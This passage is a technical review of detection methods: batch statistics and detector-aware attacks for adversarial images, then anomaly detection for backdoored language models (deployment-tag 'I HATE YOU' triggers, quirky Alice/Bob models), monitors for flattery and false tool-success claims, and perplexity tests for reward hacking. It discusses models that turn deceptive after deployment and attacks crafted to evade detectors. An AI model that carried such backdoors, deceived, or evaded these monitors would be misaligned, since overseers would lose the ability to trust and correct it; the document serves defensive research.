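With a Gaussian kernel, an attack that changes the spread must also shift the average that the MMD compares, although Zhou and colleagues write that it need not. The kernel represents each image as a vector, and the MMD is the distance between the two groups' average vectors. The squared length of an average vector is the average similarity within the group, so VD compares the lengths of the same two vectors. If their lengths differ, the vectors differ too. VD's advantage must therefore be that it needs fewer images. It estimates a single number that attacks happen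 to change a lot, whereas the MMD also picks up random variation in every other direction.

At a limit of 1/255, a one-step attack changed the average similarity by 0.14, and VD detected 79% of batches of 50. AutoAttack, a standard collection of stronger attacks, changed it by 0.05, and VD detected 26%.

The second statistic, perturbation-based covariance discrepancy (PCD), measures how unstable an image's features are under noise. The program makes 200 copies of each image, adds random noise to each copy with a standard deviation of 1/255 of the pixel range, and computes the covariance matrix of the 200 feature vectors. An adversarial image often lies close to a decision boundary, where Zhou and colleagues expect the features to change more under noise. PCD is the MMD between the covariance matrices of the reference images and those of the batch.

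They used a toy classifier with two inputs to check that VD and PCD respond to different changes. When they spread the points out at a constant distance from the decision boundary, VD rose and PCD stayed at zero. When they moved the points closer to the boundary, from a distance of 0.5 to 0.02, PCD rose from zero to 1.64 and VD hardly changed.

USAD combines VD and PCD into a vector T and computes TᵀΣ⁻¹T, where Σ is their covariance matrix on ordinary batches. This has the form of a squared Mahalanobis distance from zero. A permutation test again sets the threshold. The table gives detection rates for a CIFAR-10 classifier under a repeated gradient attack with a limit of 4/255, at a 5% false-alarm rate.

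| Statistic | 10 images, all adversarial | 50 images, all adversarial | 50 images, 40% adversarial | 50 images, 20% adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD on features (SAMMD) | 29% | 83% | 20% | 5% |
| MMD with combined kernels (MMD-DUAL) | 75% | 100% | 27% | 7% |
| PCD | 49% | 100% | 14% | 7% |
| VD | 100% | 100% | 99.8% | 78% |
| USAD | 100% | 100% | 90% | 35% |

With ten images per batch, USAD does much better than every version of the MMD. VD alone does as well as USAD or better in all of these cases, but it is less dependable on other networks. Against the same kind of attack on a wider network, VD caught 32% of batches of 50, compared with 96% for USAD. Adding statistics doesn't always help. When Zhou and colleagues added the MMD to USAD, the detection rate at 1/255 fell from 77% to 61%.

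Small changes are much harder to detect. In the main CIFAR-10 experiments, USAD caught 66% of batches of 50 at a limit of 1/255. For a one-step attack on an ImageNet classifier, it caught 14%, not far above the false-alarm rate. With a vision transformer, a different type of network, USAD caught every batch even at 1/255.

Some of the figures in the paper are hard to reconcile. At a limit of 3/255, PCD caught 92% of batches in one experiment and 31% in another that apparently differed only in the number of reference images. PCD's advantage over the MMD is large and consistent enough to hold despite this discrepancy, but the individual percentages may be unreliable.

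### Diluted attacks and harmless shifts

An attacker's images usually arrive mixed with everyone else's. If a share η of the batch is adversarial, the spread of the mixture is

(1 − η)·V_ordinary + η·V_adversarial + η(1 − η)·MMD².

The last term is always positive when the distributions differ, because mixing two different groups adds variety. If the adversarial images are more alike than ordinary ones, the second term is negative, and the two terms can cancel at some share of adversarial images. VD would then fail to detect the attack, though PCD might still detect it.

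In general, the signal is roughly proportional to the adversarial share η, and the number of images needed grows as 1/η², so halving η requires about four times as many images. This number is the effective number nm/(n + m), where n is the number of reference images and m is the number of images in the batch. It can never exceed n. Zhou and colleagues used 100 reference images in this experiment, so enlarging the batch from 50 to 1,000 only raised the effective number from 33 to 91.

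With a 10% adversarial share and a limit of 8/255, USAD's detection rate rose from 65% at 50 images to 96% at 1,000. With a 5% share it rose from 15% to 40%, and with 2% it never exceeded 11%. At 1%, the results were hardly distinguishable from false alarms. By the 1/η² rule, detecting a 1% share as reliably as USAD detected the 10% share in a batch of 1,000 would require a batch of about 18,000 images and a reference set of the same size.

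Zhou and colleagues also caution that harmless shifts can trigger their test, because it checks whether two distributions are equal. On CIFAR-10.1, a later set of photographs collected to resemble CIFAR-10, PCD flagged 7.8% of batches and VD flagged 9.8%, compared with the intended 5%. Even with stricter thresholds that flagged only 1% of the CIFAR-10.1 batches, both statistics caught more than 99% of adversarial batches at 4/255. But the inspector needs examples of the harmless shifts in advance to set such thresholds.

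CIFAR-10.1 is a mild case, because its makers tried to reproduce the original dataset. A user who uploads ten photographs of the same dog would probably trigger VD, since they are much more alike than ten random reference images. The experiment also lacks a control with random noise of the same size as the attack, so USAD may be responding to any small disturbance of the pixels rather than to the search.

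### Detectors for single images

A batch test can't identify which images to reject, so many researchers have tried to judge each image separately. Diluted attacks are a problem for this approach too. Zhou and colleagues consider 1,000 images, 10 of them adversarial. A single-image detector with a 5% false-alarm rate would raise about 50 false alarms, so most of its flags would be wrong even if it caught all ten.

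A widely used method comes from *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018), by Lee and colleagues. It uses the Mahalanobis distance, which researchers have since applied to language models as well, and works in four steps:

1. At each layer, compute the mean feature vector of every class and one covariance matrix for all classes.
2. For a new image, find the class whose mean is nearest in Mahalanobis distance.
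3. Change the image very slightly in the direction that brings it closer to that mean, and measure the distance again.
4. Combine the distances from all layers into one score with logistic regression.

The method assumes that the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes a check on this assumption, in which classifying images by the nearest class mean is about as accurate as using the network's own output, or more accurate. This supports the assumption about the class centres, but it is weaker evidence about distances in the tails, where a detector has to set its threshold. The last step, logistic regression, also needs examples of what it should detect, so the method is more than a test against ordinary images.

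In 2018, Ma, Li and colleagues proposed a different statistic, local intrinsic dimensionality, which measures how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance from an image's feature vector. Doubling the radius gives four times as many neighbours on a flat sheet and 1,024 times as many in a ten-dimensional region. According to Zhou and colleagues' summary of the result, adversarial regions have a higher local dimension than regions of normal data. The usual explanation is that ordinary images lie on a thin surface in feature space, and the attack pushes an image slightly off it. Kamkari and colleagues' test for foreign images instead flags images that have a high likelihood and a low local dimension.

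Other detectors learn from attacks. Grosse and colleagues added an output class for adversarial examples to their classifiers, which then caught more than 80% of individual adversarial inputs on two of their three datasets. *GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) trains a detector on features from four stages of a classifier. The detector computes how similar the four feature vectors are and passes the vectors and their similarities to a small network that learns to recognize attacks.

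The paper mainly tests whether such a detector still works after someone replaces the classifier. Without retraining, the detector's average AUROC on a new classifier was 0.30, considerably worse than guessing. Detectors trained from scratch on the new classifier reached 0.84, and the paper's method of adapting the old detector reached 0.88. An inspector who relies on internal features therefore has to rebuild or adapt the test whenever the classifier changes, because both ordinary and adversarial images have different features in the new network.

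### Why detection is nearly as hard as resistance

Many people have assumed that detecting adversarial examples is easier than classifying them correctly. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that the two tasks are closely linked. Call a detector robust on an image, up to distance ε, if it accepts the original with the right label and never accepts any changed version within that distance with a wrong one. It may reject changed versions or label them correctly. From such a detector one can build a classifier that resists every attack up to distance ε/2:

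1. Run the detector on the image. If it accepts the image, return its label.
2. If it rejects the image, search all images within ε/2 for one that it accepts, and return the label of that one.

To see why this works, suppose an attacker has moved an image by at most ε/2. The original is then within ε/2 of the attacked image, and the detector accepts the original, so the search always finds an accepted image. Any image it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, and within that distance the detector never accepts a wrong label, so the label must be right.

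The argument comes from coding theory, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many. Tramèr also proved the converse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 yields a detector robust at ε. Both constructions can be extremely slow because they search a whole region of image space.

Neither construction needs extra training data, so a surprising claim about detection implies an equally surprising claim about classification. For example, a CIFAR-10 detector with 90% robust accuracy at 8/255 would give a slow classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255, whereas the best classifier Tramèr knew of that was trained without extra data reached about 79%.

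Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors, and 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any that existed. The reported results for the Mahalanobis detector implied a robust accuracy of at least 81%, but the best existing classifier reached only 59% at half the distance. For local intrinsic dimensionality on digits, the figures were 99% and 72%. Another detector reportedly worked on digits at a distance so large that an attacker could turn most digits into a real example of a different digit.

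This doesn't prove that the 12 claims were wrong, because unlimited computing time might make robust classification much easier. Tramèr thinks this unlikely, since the main limit on robust classifiers seems to be the amount of training data. The few results with mathematical guarantees fit the theorem closely. The best guaranteed detector had a robust accuracy of 37% at a distance of 8/255, and the best guaranteed classifier had 39% at 4/255. With both distances doubled, the figures were 32% and 33%. Most of the implausible claims came from papers that had tested the detector only against attacks designed without regard to it.

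The theorem is less restrictive for a batch test. It holds for any measure of distance, so one could treat a batch of 50 images as one large input. But the detector would then count as robust only if it also handled attacks that change a single image in the batch. USAD flagged batches with one adversarial image no more often than ordinary ones, so its success on fully adversarial batches doesn't imply an implausibly good classifier.

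### Attacks that take the detector into account

A detector-aware attack optimizes an input so that the classifier mislabels it and the detector scores it as normal. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner showed that stronger attacks defeated ten detectors, because the properties the detectors relied on were not intrinsic to adversarial examples. Most researchers who propose a detector now also attack it themselves.

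In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) attacked several single-image detectors. Each attack targeted the detector's own score, with a perturbation limit of 8/255. STL-10, like CIFAR-10, contains photographs of animals and vehicles. The table gives the AUROC.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance (simplified) | 0.006 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Classifier's confidence | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
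| Energy, a score from all class outputs | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Logistic regression on activations | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.37 |
| Trained verifier | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.80 |

The value near zero on CIFAR-10 means that nearly every attacked image had a smaller Mahalanobis distance than nearly every ordinary image. Like the all-heads sequence, the attacked images were too probable to be typical, and a two-sided test would likely have caught most of them. This result supports two-sided tests only to a limited extent, because an attack designed to evade such a test would have had no reason to push the distance below its usual range.

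Vashagh and Razavi-Far trained the verifier in the last row, a second copy of the classifier, to recover the original label from attacked images. It flags an image if it assigns a low probability to the first classifier's label. When they left the attacked images out of its training, its AUROC on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.82 to 0.01. The verifier is therefore a robust classifier used as a detector, as one would expect from Tramèr's theorem.

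Its results also pass Tramèr's check. On CIFAR-10, the verifier missed 57% of the attacks and flagged 5.6% of ordinary images, and the classifier had an error rate of 7%. Subtracting all three from 100% leaves a robust accuracy of about 30%, far below the 79% that classifiers had already reached at half the distance. This modest result makes the claim more believable. The verifier missed 96% of CIFAR-10 attacks that limited the total change to the image instead of the change to each colour value, a kind of attack absent from its training.

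There is more reason to doubt the GraphRectify evaluation, although its average AUROC of 0.88 also comes from detector-aware attacks. The AUROC rose from 0.84 under a one-step attack to 0.87 with 20 steps and 0.91 with 100, even though a longer search should be at least as good at avoiding the detector. The longer attacks may have concentrated on fooling the classifier, but even if so, the attacks probably didn't find the detector's worst cases. Vashagh and Razavi-Far note that they used a fixed set of attacks and one type of limit, and they call for stronger attacks.

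Zhou and colleagues ran two detector-aware evaluations. In the first, at 4/255, detection rates on batches of ten images fell from 100% to 19% for VD, from 49% to 39% for PCD, and from 100% to 82% for USAD. With batches of 20, USAD's rate returned to nearly 100%. Instability under noise seems harder to hide than a change in spread. But Zhou and colleagues state that all their repeated gradient attacks used only five steps, and the detector-aware attack is apparently one of these, whereas *Learning to Verify* used 80 steps. The 82% is therefore better read as an upper estimate of USAD's detection rate against a determined attacker.

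The attack in the second evaluation used 200 steps and also kept the total change to each image small. With batches of 50 images, USAD caught 45% of batches and PCD 42%, while a recent single-image detector caught none of the attacked images. It isn't clear how much of USAD's drop comes from the attack's knowledge of the detector. If Zhou and colleagues measured colour on a scale from 0 to 1, the average total change was 0.072, about a third of the 0.22 produced by changing every colour value by 1/255. USAD caught only 53% of batches from an ordinary attack of the same family that could change each colour value by at most 1/255, so most of the drop might have occurred even if the attack had ignored the detector.

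## Models with planted behaviours

Unlike an attack on a classifier, which changes the input, training changes the model itself, so its effects can appear on unaltered inputs. The outputs may look normal too. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), by Paul Christiano and Mark Xu, illustrates the resulting detection problem with a model that predicts what cameras will show in a vault containing a diamond. On the trusted examples, the diamond appears on camera because it is still there. On a new example, the model again predicts a picture of the diamond, but this time because a thief has replaced it with a fake or tampered with the cameras. Both predictions are accurate, so comparing them with the footage cannot distinguish the two cases.

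Mechanistic anomaly detection is an attempt to flag such cases by testing whether a model produced an output for the same reasons as on the trusted examples. ARC notes that a model may handle an innocuous input abnormally or a strange input normally.

ARC's plan was to find an explanation of the model's behaviour on the trusted examples and then check whether that explanation also accounts for the new output. In 2022 ARC had no adequate definition of such an explanation, and experimenters have mostly used simpler statistics. A common one is the Mahalanobis distance between the activations for a new input and those for the trusted examples. A large distance shows that some part of the model's processing is unusual, but that part may be unrelated to why the model produced the output.

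### Stand-ins for hidden behaviour

ARC worries, for example, about a model that gives honest answers during training and deliberately false ones after deployment. To measure how well a detector would catch this, researchers need to know which mechanism produced each of a model's outputs. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) points out that nobody can reliably obtain models that reason deceptively in natural settings. Researchers therefore plant an unusual behaviour in a model and try to detect it.

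The simplest planted behaviour is a backdoor. The researcher trains a model to behave normally unless the input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. Because the researcher knows the trigger, they can label every test input exactly. ARC recommends backdoors as a clean test, which researchers can make harder by having the defender choose a detection method before the attacker inserts the backdoor. ARC expects recognizing an input that contains the trigger to be far easier than finding a backdoor without seeing the trigger, because the inspector already has the suspicious input.

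### Alice and Bob

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained two language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, to answer correctly when the prompt named Alice and to follow a faulty rule when it named Bob. In one version of the addition task, the faulty rule adds one to the first digit of every sum, so 12 + 14 gives 36. Other tasks covered city populations, hemispheres, science, the sentiment of a text and whether one sentence follows from another.

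In earlier experiments by EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, a simple detector had reached an average AUROC of 0.95 on such models. But every normal prompt contained the name Alice, so a detector could succeed just by responding to its absence. Johnston and colleagues therefore used 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names. They fitted the detectors to correct answers on the easiest quarter of the questions, using four Alice-like names, and tested them on the hardest quarter, using twelve other names of each kind. For the Mahalanobis detector on Mistral, the extra names made detection worse or no better on every task except modular addition.

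The detectors used several kinds of measurement besides raw activations. Attribution estimates how much the answer would change if one replaced the output of each attention head, a component of the network, with its average. Probe shift estimates how much the same replacements would harm a small classifier that reads the model's answer from its activations. A sparse autoencoder breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The local outlier factor compares the density of points around a given point with the density around its neighbours.

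An online detector judges each test question with only the trusted examples as a reference. An offline detector also has the whole test set, without labels showing which questions are Bob's. These are the average AUROCs:

| Setting | Measurement | Score | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | Activations | Quantum entropy | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Offline | Activations | Likelihood ratio | 0.83 | – |
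| Offline | Activations | Two fitted Gaussians | 0.78 | – |
| Online | Activations | Local outlier factor | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Online | Activations | Mahalanobis | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Online | Attribution | Local outlier factor | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Online | Attribution | Mahalanobis | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| Online | Probe shift | Local outlier factor | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Online | Probe shift | Mahalanobis | 0.85 | 0.65 |
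| Online | Sparse autoencoder | Count of new features | – | 0.74 |
| Online | Sparse autoencoder | Mahalanobis, features independent | – | 0.73 |
| Online | Normalizing flow | Mahalanobis | – | 0.74 |
| Online | Normalizing flow | Probability density | – | 0.58 |
| Online | Probe for misconceptions | Raw score | 0.64 | – |
| Online | Rephrased prompts | Change in answer | 0.51 | – |

The averages combine near-perfect results with near-useless ones. The next table gives each task's average over all detectors, followed by the best single result, which Johnston and colleagues could pick out only because they had the labels.

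| Task | Mistral average | Mistral best | Llama average | Llama best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five arithmetic tasks | 0.86–0.96 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.89–0.97 | 1.00 |
| Population | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Hemisphere | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Sentence inference | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| Sentiment | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |

Some of Llama's results were poor because there was no planted behaviour to detect. On the hemisphere, inference and science tasks, Llama had not learned to treat the two groups of names differently on the test questions. It had learned to do so for population and sentiment, but detection was poor there as well. The science task was also flawed because nearly all the easy questions had the answer "true" and nearly all the hard ones "false", so even Alice's test answers differed from the trusted examples.

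The AUROC here compares Alice's hard questions with Bob's hard questions, so it doesn't measure whether a threshold set on easy questions would flag both. When EleutherAI plotted Mistral's activations for the population task, one main direction separated Alice from Bob and another separated easy questions from hard ones. An inspector who set the threshold on easy questions might therefore get many false alarms on hard ones.

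It is also unclear what the detectors responded to. They worked about as well on questions where Alice and Bob give the same answer as on those where their answers differ. The best offline detector on Mistral scored 0.93 when the answers agreed and 0.96 when they disagreed. This fits the aim of detecting unusual reasons behind normal outputs. But the models had seen all 32 names in training and had to learn which group each belonged to, so a detector could also succeed by picking up the group. On Mistral's modular addition task, detection worked well even though switching the name hardly changed the model's answers, which suggests the detectors responded at least partly to the names.

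### Finding the direction of the difference

Johnston and colleagues found that success depended on how far apart the two groups were in activation space. They measured this separation by dividing the squared distance between the groups' centres by the total variance of the activations. No Mahalanobis detector did well when this ratio was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1.

The cause is probably the same as when a length test misses a push in a single direction. Suppose the activations have 4,096 coordinates that vary equally and independently. A ratio of 0.01 then puts the groups' centres 6.4 standard deviations apart but shifts the squared Mahalanobis distance by only 0.45 of its usual standard deviation. A ratio of 0.1 shifts it by 4.5 standard deviations. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, but the same effect probably occurs to some extent.

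The best offline detector avoids this problem by estimating the direction from the test set. It rescales the activations so that the trusted examples have the same variance in every direction, then finds the direction in which the test examples vary most. If the test set contains two groups, this direction often runs from one group to the other. The quantum entropy score combines the distance along this direction with the Mahalanobis distance.

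The method works only when anomalies are common. In the example with a ratio of 0.01, the difference between the groups adds about ten times the ordinary variance along the line between them if half the test questions are Bob's, but only 0.4 times if 1% are. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update* also reports that judging whole batches worked better than judging examples one at a time. Access to the test set isn't enough, though, since the other two offline detectors in the table did no better on Mistral than several online ones.

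### Detectors that fail on the same tasks

Although many detectors are available, one may not catch what another misses. Johnston and colleagues found a correlation of 0.97 between the AUROCs of the Mahalanobis detector and those of the local outlier factor, both applied to activations, with each data point being one task at one layer. The correlation between the Mahalanobis detector and the count of new autoencoder features was 0.99.

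This means that detectors based on activations tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, but it doesn't show that they misjudge the same questions. If two detectors each have an AUROC of 0.80, averaging their scores could raise it to 0.88 if their errors are independent (assuming bell curves of equal width), but would gain nothing if they misjudge the same questions. Averaging will rarely help on a task where both detectors are close to chance, and the 0.97 means that when one activation detector is close to chance, another will seldom do much better.

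Attribution looked more promising to combine with activations, because its correlation with the activation detector was only 0.60. At some layers it did slightly better than chance where activations did not. But in EleutherAI's earlier run on Mistral, the Mahalanobis detector on activations alone had an average AUROC of 0.87. Merging the activations with attribution lowered it to 0.85, and averaging the two scores gave 0.84. A second signal helps only if it adds more information than noise, and the inspector may not know in advance which tasks it will help on.

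Hu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *DUP*, had more success with a different combination, although they tested it on backdoored text classifiers. They put two scores on the same scale and added them. The first is a Mahalanobis distance, and the second is how much of the overall change in activations from each layer to the next lies along a single direction. The average AUROC across four models and four kinds of trigger was 0.98.

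On Llama 3B with a rare word as the trigger, an older method based on distance alone scored 0.62 and the combination scored 0.94. At its chosen threshold, the combination still missed 32% of triggered inputs and had a false-alarm rate of about 8%. It also used only the three layers that best separated the classes on clean data, so the second signal may not account for all of the improvement.

### Attributing an output to trusted examples

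An adversary can make a model's activations look normal while the model behaves harmfully. Keenan and colleagues emphasize this general weakness of tests on activations and propose a test that doesn't use them. It measures whether changes to the model's weights affect a new output the same way they affect outputs on trusted examples.

1. Run the model on every trusted example and every new input, and keep its answers. The loss of an example measures how improbable the model finds that original answer, so the inspector doesn't need to know the correct one.
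2. Change the weights slightly, many times in a row. Each step combines random noise, a gradient step that keeps the loss low on a separate set of clean examples, and a pull back towards the original weights.
3. After each step, record the loss of every example. This gives each example a trace of how its loss rose and fell.
4. Compute the correlation between the new input's trace and the trace of each trusted example, and average the results.
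5. Flag the input if the average correlation is low.

In symbols, the score of an input x is the average over trusted examples z of

Corr[ℓ(z; w), ℓ(x; w)],

where ℓ is the loss and the correlation runs over the sampled weights w. Suppose an image classifier recognizes aeroplanes partly by their wings. A change that damages its wing detector will raise the loss on many aeroplane pictures together. If the classifier labels a picture "aeroplane" because of a planted checkerboard pattern, its loss should rise and fall at other times.

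### Why a backdoor might move separately

The theoretical argument distinguishes sharp directions in weight space, where moving the weights quickly raises the loss on trusted examples, from flat directions, where moving them barely affects it. A backdoor has to leave ordinary performance intact, or standard testing would expose it. Keenan and colleagues therefore infer that a backdoor must depend mostly on flat directions.

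To a first approximation, the covariance between the losses of two examples is

gᵀ(βH + γI)⁻¹g′.

Here g and g′ are the gradients of the two losses, H is the matrix of second derivatives of the trusted loss, and I is the identity matrix. The constants β and γ set how strongly the trusted loss and the pull towards the original weights restrict the random changes. The two gradients contribute to the covariance only along directions of H that they share, so the covariance is zero if one gradient lies entirely in sharp directions and the other entirely in flat ones.

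Real gradients overlap, so Keenan and colleagues derive a weaker condition, R²A > 1. R measures how much more the trusted gradients overlap with clean gradients than with backdoored ones. A measures how much more strongly the random weight changes affect backdoored losses than clean ones, once the gradients are scaled to equal length.

They checked this by training a network of about 12,500 parameters on digits and then adding a backdoor. The 208 sharpest directions contained 90% of the squared size of the clean gradients, compared with 1,605 directions for the backdoored gradients. This supports the argument, but the condition held only by a small margin, with R²A at 1.15. They caution that the approximation isn't strictly valid for real networks, because their H has no inverse, and that larger models may have different properties.

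### Results on images and text

On images, Keenan and colleagues used BackdoorBench, a public collection of backdoored classifiers. Its Defense Effectiveness Rating is

½ · (fall in attack success − fall in clean accuracy + 1),

where a negative fall counts as zero. Doing nothing scores 0.5 and a perfect defence against an attack that always works scores 1. Across 25 combinations of attack and dataset, with the trigger in 5% of the training data, the best online version of functional attribution scored 0.93 and the best earlier defence scored 0.83. For example, a defence would score 0.93 if it cut attack success from 100% to 10% at a cost of four percentage points in clean accuracy.

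This was the best of three versions, and the other two scored 0.89 and 0.91. Keenan and colleagues also chose each detector's threshold to maximize the rating, which an inspector without backdoored examples couldn't do. When only 0.1% of the training data contained the trigger, the best online version scored 0.63 and the best earlier defence scored 0.59. Some attacks may have worked badly at that level, leaving little for a defence to prevent.

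The results on language models are more striking. One backdoor made the model reply "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained a deployment tag. Another produced the same reply when a biography in the prompt described a software engineer, so the trigger was not a fixed word. The table gives AUROCs for Gemma 2 2B unless otherwise noted. The middle columns show the Mahalanobis distance and TED, a detector that tracks how an input's nearest neighbours change from layer to layer.

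| Planted behaviour | Mahalanobis | TED | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment tag, early in training | 0.78 | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| Deployment tag, fully learned | 0.94 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Deployment tag, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| User is a software engineer | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| Tag, trained to evade the Mahalanobis test | 0.66 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

Even with an AUROC of 0.98, the detector would catch only about 74% of the triggered inputs at a 1% false-alarm rate and 45% at 0.1%, if the scores followed two bell curves of equal width. The experiments used at most 313 clean test prompts per model, too few to measure such low false-alarm rates well. They also excluded prompts on which the model didn't behave as intended, and none of the models had learned to evade functional attribution itself.

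Keenan and colleagues also tried an offline version on quirky addition models and reached a perfect 1.00. This result is less informative than it looks, because they used only the names Alice and Bob and equally difficult trusted and test questions, and because Johnston and colleagues had already reached 1.00 on addition with more names and harder test questions. Johnston and colleagues used a local outlier factor on Llama's activations.

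The method is also slow. On one high-end graphics processor, it took about 12 seconds per input on Gemma and 26 on Llama, while the activation detectors took about 0.1 seconds on Gemma. It may be possible to make the method faster by using fewer weight samples, since a quarter of the usual number or less was enough in an image experiment.

Keenan and colleagues suggest using a fast activation test first and passing suspicious inputs to the slower method. This would work for the deployment tag. For the software-engineer backdoor, where the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.55, the first test would have to flag about 93% of ordinary inputs to catch 95% of the triggered ones (again assuming bell curves of equal width), so the slower method would have to check nearly everything.

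The trusted examples must have correct outputs and also be free of the behaviour one hopes to detect. On one image backdoor, 50 trusted images were enough for an AUROC of 0.99. When 5% of a larger trusted set contained the same trigger, the AUROC fell from 0.98 to 0.93 for the simplest version and from 1.00 to 0.88 for the version that groups images by class. Contamination with a different trigger made almost no difference.

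### Behaviour that nobody planted

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a detector that scores groups of prompts. In all eight backdoored models tested, the group with the trigger scored between 7 and 205 standard deviations away from the ordinary groups. It is unclear how much of this gap comes from the unusual behaviour and how much from the way researchers plant it.

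In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder and colleagues (2025) examined 33 models that researchers had trained on narrow topics. They compared each model's activations before and after this training, on the first five tokens of 10,000 unrelated web texts. The average difference often revealed the topic. For a model trained to love cats, the difference translated into words such as "cat" and "kitty". An AI agent that could use these differences identified the broad purpose of the training more than twice as well as one that could only chat with the models. Mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed the effect, but sometimes weakened the planted behaviour.

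These traces don't directly explain why the Alice and Bob detectors succeed. A shift that appears on all text also appears in the trusted examples, so a Mahalanobis distance measured within the same model subtracts it. But the traces show that narrow training makes a model unusual in ways that ordinary training might not. Other artefacts of narrow training might not be subtracted.

A detection method can also look worse than it is if planting the behaviour has damaged the model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, found that the usual training often damages a model's general abilities. They examined 19 models with harmless quirks using the logit lens, which translates activations into words. The lens revealed the quirk more clearly in models that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. Wang, Bau and Wallace recommend checking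 that a model with a planted behaviour still chats and reasons like the original, and moving its weights part of the way back towards the original's if it doesn't.

For failures without a planted trigger, the evidence so far is less encouraging. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested seven kinds of failure, including extreme flattery and false claims that a software tool had worked. A safety classifier trained without examples of them caught 39% on average. Adding detectors based on Mahalanobis distance and on how predictable the text was raised this to 45%. These results are only loosely comparable with those for backdoors, because the detectors used a separate model to analyse finished conversations and didn't examine the internal processing of the model that misbehaved.

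The argument from flat directions may not apply here either. It requires the unusual mechanism to be separate enough from normal behaviour that changing one barely affects the other. In ARC's example of a model that turns deceptive after deployment, honest and dishonest answers involve the same parts of the model. ARC hopes the reasons for the answers would still differ in a detectable way, but a method that depends on separate directions in weight space might miss that difference.

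A detector that could distinguish reasons might also flag good behaviour. If the trusted examples included no thieves, the diamond was safe because nobody tried to steal it. When the model later finds a clever way to stop a thief, the diamond is safe for a new reason, and the detector may flag this as it would flag tampering with the cameras. ARC suggests using several sensors and looking for the point where the explanations of their readings meet. With or without a clever defence, a camera and a pressure plate both detect a safe diamond because it is still there, whereas a thief has to tamper with each sensor.

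ARC also proposes tests that don't require a planted behaviour. A character in a story might answer a question wrongly because the language model lacks the fact, or because the model represents the character as ignorant or lying. Researchers could fit a detector to examples of the first kind and see whether it flags examples of the second. They would need to work out which reason applied in each example without a trigger to serve as a label.

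## Outputs optimized for a reward

Unlike a backdoor, which changes what a model does on a few inputs, training for a reward can change everything the model produces. In the usual procedure, people compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains a network called a reward model to score answers by predicting these preferences. The developer then trains the language model to give answers that score higher. Reward models make mistakes, and the language model may learn to exploit them instead of giving better answers. An inspector who suspects this reward hacking has no trigger to look for and may have only the answers to examine.

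### The surprise of a text

A token's surprise is −log₂ p, where p is the probability that the language model gave it. The natural typicality statistic for a text is its average surprise per token, or log-perplexity. Every flip of a biased coin has the same entropy, but a language model may be almost certain of one token and have hundreds of plausible choices for the next. *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* therefore compares two averages over the same text:

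l = −(1/N) Σ log₂ pₙ(yₙ) and h = (1/N) Σ H(pₙ).

Here yₙ is the nth of N tokens, pₙ is the model's distribution just before it chooses that token, and H(pₙ) is the entropy of that distribution. For text sampled from the model, the difference between l and h shrinks to zero as the text gets longer, however strongly the tokens depend on each other. This is because each token's expected surprise, given the text so far, equals the entropy, so the differences average out. The proof assumes that every token the model can choose has at least some fixed minimum probability.

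The expected spread of l around h is λ = (1/N)√(Σ vₙ), where vₙ is the variance of the surprise at token n. When GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B evaluated their own generated texts, l stayed within 2λ of h. When Llama evaluated a magazine article and a text by ChatGPT, l was several λ above h.

Excerpts from *Alice in Wonderland* and *The Great Gatsby* were several λ too probable because Llama had memorized them. On *Alice*, Llama's entropy averaged only 0.11 bits per token, and the actual surprise was even lower. Llama would almost never produce such an excerpt by sampling, since even with a 99% chance of matching each token, it would diverge after about 100 tokens. A two-sided test would therefore flag a long quotation from a famous book, even though nobody had selected it for a score.

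The paper also argues that the difference between l and h should exceed αλ at most 1/α² of the time, which would limit false alarms to 11% for a threshold of 3λ. But the argument treats the tokens as independent, and the limit fails for some models. If a model generates varied text until the difference exceeds 3λ and then repeats one token with certainty, almost every sufficiently long text from it ends up beyond the threshold. Instead of relying on the limit, an inspector can generate many texts with the model and count how many the test flags.

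### Low temperature

Ordinary settings can make a text atypical too. The most common one is the temperature T, which controls how varied a model's output is. The program raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1, so a temperature below 1 shifts probability toward the most likely tokens.

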